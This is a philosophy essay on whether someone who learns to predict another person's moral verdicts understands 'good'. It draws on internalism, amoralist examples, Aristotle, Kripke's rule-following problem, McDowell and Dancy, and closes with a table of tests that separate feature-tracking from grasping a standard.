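Not everyone could use "good" in inverted commas, to mean "what other people call good". Lenman points out that if we all did, the other people would mean that too, and so on without end. The assistant's use therefore depends on somebody else using the word differently. But the same may be true of a child who is just starting to learn the word and simply trusts her parents.

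Many philosophers go further and accept motivational internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, illustrates the view's appeal with an example. On election day you convince a friend that he morally ought to vote. He says he is glad to have settled the question and sets off home to bed. When you ask about voting, he replies that he knows he ought to, but doesn't see why that gives him any motive. Most of us would find this baffling. Many internalists allow exceptions for conditions such as depression. In *The Refined Moral Problem*, for example, Smith ties judgement to motivation only when other things are equal.

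David Brink argued in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) that we can at least conceive of an amoralist, a person who understands moral words as well as anyone and makes sincere moral judgements but doesn't care. He complained that Hare's reply did not take this person seriously enough. An amoralist might also disagree with her neighbours about what is good, which suggests that she isn't merely reporting their opinions. Lenman answers that an atheist may think he interprets Scripture better than believers do.

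In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith, one of the Canberrans, argued that using moral words reliably doesn't settle whether someone has mastered them. He imagined a person blind from birth who has a machine attached to her skin that lets her feel which light a surface reflects. She calls tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as anyone. Some people would say she has mastered colour words, while others would say she hasn't, because mastery requires the ability to have the right visual experiences. Those who deny her mastery already accept that she is reliable, so her reliability can't settle the dispute. Smith thought the same was true of amoralists, who in his view try to make moral judgements and fail.

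The comparison shows that a good record of labeling cases correctly doesn't settle whether someone grasps the standard. But everyone agrees that there is something about red that the blind person has never experienced, whereas Brink and Smith disagree about whether an amoralist's understanding lacks anything.

Bromwich uses an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge that doesn't assume the answer. A man, whom Bromwich calls Albert, can pick out sofas as well as anybody, but he has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects and that most of them would collapse under any real weight. He labels sofas correctly without understanding what a sofa is. The example is convincing, but Albert's misunderstanding becomes obvious as soon as he talks about sofas, whereas an amoralist, as Bromwich acknowledges, might say all the usual things about morality. The story shows that understanding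 takes more than correct labelling, but it doesn't show that what is missing is motivation.

Bromwich also discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce that seems to favour Brink. Eugenie has a sensitive moral sense until some sadistic libertines corrupt her. She still calls charity good and debauchery wicked, but now the good repels her and the wicked attracts her. Many philosophers find such a purely evil person hard to believe in, but the example would work as well if she had merely become indifferent. It would be odd if Eugenie had forgotten what the words mean, and she could presumably still explain to a child why charity is good. An internalist can insist that she no longer makes genuine moral judgements, but then a person can lose the ability to make them without losing anything she needs to tell good acts from bad ones.

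A whole world of such people is harder to imagine. Lenman describes a planet called Amorality, where "moral scientists" discover moral facts out of curiosity and the discoveries never change anyone's behaviour. He finds the story preposterous, and thinks it shouldn't seem so if Brink is right. He also supposes that these aliens never eat, but study a property that all and only delicious foods happen to have. They could list the delicious foods perfectly without having the concept of deliciousness. This suggests that nobody could have learned "good" if no one had ever cared about anything. It doesn't follow that every competent speaker has to care. Eugenie no longer does, though she did when she learned the word.

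Wanting to be good is not enough either. The assistant might be anxious to do whatever the head would call good, and change her behaviour whenever he changed his mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation*, Smith argued that anyone who rejects internalism has to explain good people's behaviour in much this way, as coming from a general desire to do whatever is right. He called this desire a fetish, because good people care directly about things like justice and the welfare of those they love. His opponents reply that a person can have both kinds of concern. Most decent people probably do, but the assistant might have only the general desire.

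### Knowing why

Albert was wrong about what sofas are for, and the assistant may similarly not know why the acts she calls good are good. Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, explains that Aristotle distinguished "the that" from "the because". Someone who has "the that" knows that certain acts are noble or just, and someone who has "the because" also understands why. Aristotle quoted the poet Hesiod, who ranked the man who knows for himself first, the man who takes good advice to heart second, and the man who does neither last.

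Even "the that" takes more than a correct verdict. A child may believe that it is just to share his belongings because he has heard so, but on Burnyeat's reading he has not learned it for himself until he has practised sharing and come to enjoy it because it is just. He may still be unable to say why it is just. Explaining why takes practical wisdom, which will also correct some of his earlier ideas about which acts are noble. Burnyeat thinks the child draws a general attitude from scattered cases, and that no set of rules can replace it. By this standard the assistant may not even have "the that", since she has only read files.

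This explains how practice could teach something that files can't. But learning to enjoy an activity doesn't show that it deserves to be enjoyed. A boy on Hare's island who goes on raids from childhood will probably come to love raiding as something brave and noble. Aristotle assumed a good upbringing, so his account is of little help to someone who wants to find out whether hers was good.

Alison Hills gave a more detailed account of knowing why in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. She asks a trustworthy friend, who says it is. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. To understand why, she would also have to be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons herself. She would need to be able to do the same in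 similar cases where the reasons differ, such as eating eggs or an animal that died of old age.

The head could ask his assistant why it was good of the boy to own up, and whether it would have been as good if he had known that a teacher had seen him, or if he had done it to get a friend into trouble as well. If she has only learned to predict the head's verdicts, she may judge these variations correctly and still be unable to connect her answers to reasons.

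However, many good judges are bad at explaining, like Hare's trappers or Churchland's Aunt Betty after her stroke. It seems wrong to say that Aunt Betty understood fairness less well than an articulate student who keeps the biggest pastry for himself. One could relax the requirement, so that cutting smaller pieces when another child arrives counts as grasping the reason. That seems sensible, but it makes understanding mainly an ability to extend verdicts to new cases. Explanations are then one kind of evidence for that ability, and an imperfect one, because people can memorize them and language models can list most of the considerations that philosophers think relevant to a dilemma.

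### Going on in the same way

Explanations also come to an end. The head might say that the boy did well to own up because he spared someone else an undeserved punishment. If the assistant asks why that matters, the head will soon have nothing to add, and will just expect her to see that it does. It is not obvious what makes it true that the head is following a standard and the assistant isn't.

Saul Kripke raised a doubt of this sort about everyone in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. When someone asks you for 68 + 57, you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", where

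*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

In that case you should have answered 5. Your past answers fit both rules, and the sceptic can reinterpret any instruction you gave yourself, such as "count the two heaps together". Being disposed to say 125 doesn't show that 125 is correct. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and a disposition is a fact about what you will say, whereas the sceptic asked what you should say. Pettit tried to answer this by appealing to the inclination people have when nothing interferes.

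The sceptic can say the same about the head, whose verdicts so far fit countless standards. Kripke took from Wittgenstein the suggestion that we count a person as meaning addition when her answers agree with ours often enough. The assistant already passes that test, but so would anyone in a slave-owning society who agreed with that society's verdicts.

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell accepted part of Kripke's point. He thought that we go on in the same way, even in arithmetic, only because we share the reactions we acquired when we learned our practices. Nothing behind those practices guarantees it, though we like to think that understanding a rule keeps us on course as rails keep a train. McDowell admitted that this thought can cause vertigo, but he held that answers can still be correct. Anyone who can add can see that 68 + 57 is 125, and it is a mistake to want to check this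 from a position outside arithmetic. Similarly, a kind person can see that it would be cruel to leave a friend off a guest list, although he couldn't prove it to someone with no idea of cruelty.

On this view, if the assistant is only predicting the head, she is looking at the practice from outside, like McDowell's outsider. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that McDowell and Margaret Little tied a virtuous person's beliefs to an outlook that reliably moves her to act, so that someone who remains unmoved has failed to see the situation properly. If so, caring is part of seeing, and Eugenie no longer sees what she used to. But if she still gives the same verdicts for the same reasons, it is hard to know what could be evidence for that.

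Hare's islanders have a practice too, and the raids look admirable from inside it. In later work McDowell compared people who reflect on their own outlook to sailors repairing their ship at sea, an image he took from the philosopher Otto Neurath. People can criticise any part of their outlook, but only by relying on the rest. An islander who admires loyalty, for example, might be struck by how loyally the people he raids defend one another, or he might never think about it.

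### Can anyone finish learning "good"?

If nothing fixes in advance how people will go on using a word, a learner may never finish learning it. Stanley Cavell illustrated this in *The Claim of Reason* (1979) with the word "feed". A child who has learned to feed a cat will later hear people talk about feeding a parking meter or feeding someone's pride. Nobody gave her a rule that covers these uses, but the uses aren't arbitrary. You can feed peanuts to a monkey and coins to a meter, but you can't feed a monkey by pushing coins into its mouth.

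Alice Crary applied similar ideas to ethics in *Beyond Moral Judgment* (2007). She argued that using any concept well depends on a sense of what is important, and that people can keep developing this sense throughout their lives, for instance by reading novels. If she is right, even the head hasn't completely mastered "good".

Dancy drew on Cavell to argue that nobody could fully state the rule for using a word. Whiting (2007), in *Defending Semantic Generalism*, replies that we may be able to state a rule even if it doesn't settle every case by itself. The rule for "tidy", for example, might be that a room must be neat, orderly and uncluttered. What counts as uncluttered depends on the room, so a teenager's bedroom may count as tidy when an expensive hotel room that looks the same does not. We still know from the rule what to look for. Whiting's reply seems right, but a competent speaker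 also has to know what to expect of teenagers and hotels, which the rule doesn't include.

Critics complain that Dancy describes competence without explaining it. He wrote that a competent judge brings to a case only a "contentless ability to discern what matters where it matters", which comes from a successful moral education. Nate Jackson (2016), in *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*, objects that Dancy never says how such an education would work. Jackson suggests an answer based on the American philosopher John Dewey's account of habit. Through habit, people who walk and people who use wheelchairs notice different things about the same place, without consulting a rule. Children can acquire moral habits of attention by doing things together, as when Jackson's daughter and other children at his church worked out what poor families needed and raised money to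 buy them farm animals.

This plausibly explains how some features come to stand out. But raiding is also a shared activity, and it teaches children to notice which villages have few guards.

### Testing the mimic

The head may have to decide whether his assistant is ready to take over. He could test her on cases that show whether she grasps the standard or has been reaching the same verdicts some other way. The apple shed is a useful example because we know its grades are for customers who like crunchy apples. One worker grades by redness, another by firmness, and a third knows what the customers want.

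| Test | Grades by redness | Grades by firmness | Knows what customers want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade a soft red apple | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Grade peaches, which customers like soft | Passes only by luck | Fails | Passes after asking about peaches |
| Spot one grade that the grower wrote down wrongly | Often passes | Passes | Passes |
| Spot a mistake that runs through all the grades | Fails | Fails | Can pass |
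| Say why an apple is good | "It's red" | "It's firm" | "It's firm, and they like a crunch" |
| Regrade for a sauce maker who wants soft apples | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The first two workers are feature-trackers, learners who respond only to a fixed set of descriptive features. A feature-tracker can pass the test with the soft red apple if it has settled on the right feature, and some language models have passed similar tests with moral cases. How well it copes with new kinds of thing depends on how general its features are. A tracker that judges apples by their firmness can't use that feature to pick out a good knife. Playground fights and online insults both cause pain, so a tracker that relied on that feature would often judge new kinds of act correctly, though it would also wrongly condemn painful dental treatment.

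A tracker can correct its teachers' occasional mistakes but not an error that runs through all their labels. A girl in a slave-owning society might correct such an error if she noticed that her elders pity other people in pain and asked why they made an exception of slaves. But disagreeing with one's teachers does not by itself show a grasp of the standard, since a learner who had misunderstood it would disagree with them too.

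An assistant who has memorised answers can easily fake a single reason, but those answers will soon stop fitting if the head keeps changing the details of the case and asking again. A tracker could handle even this questioning if it could report which features had raised or lowered its verdict, but it would have trouble explaining why those features should count.

The hardest test for a tracker is to revise a criterion when its purpose changes. Kovesi held that the formal element of a notion, our reason for having the notion, enables us to follow a rule. Suppose parents teach their children during a food shortage that it is good to finish everything on their plates, but then food becomes plentiful and the children start eating more than they need. Someone who knew the purpose of the lesson could drop it unaided, while a tracker would go on approving of clean plates until it received new labels.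 A learner might also pass the test by tracking purposes, if it had seen criteria change along with purposes in many other cases. But it would then be responding to what makes a criterion right or out of date, and it isn't clear how that would differ from understanding, at least for things with an agreed purpose.

None of these tests shows whether a person cares. Eugenie would pass them all, so anyone who agrees with Smith will also want to see what the assistant does when being good is inconvenient.

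When the examples are acts, the examiner can also be wrong. Suppose the assistant, after matching the head's verdicts for years, tells him he has always been too hard on children who cry when he questions them. She may have misjudged those cases, or she may have found a mistake repeated throughout his files. He can't tell which from how often they used to agree, and would have to consider whether her reasons are good.
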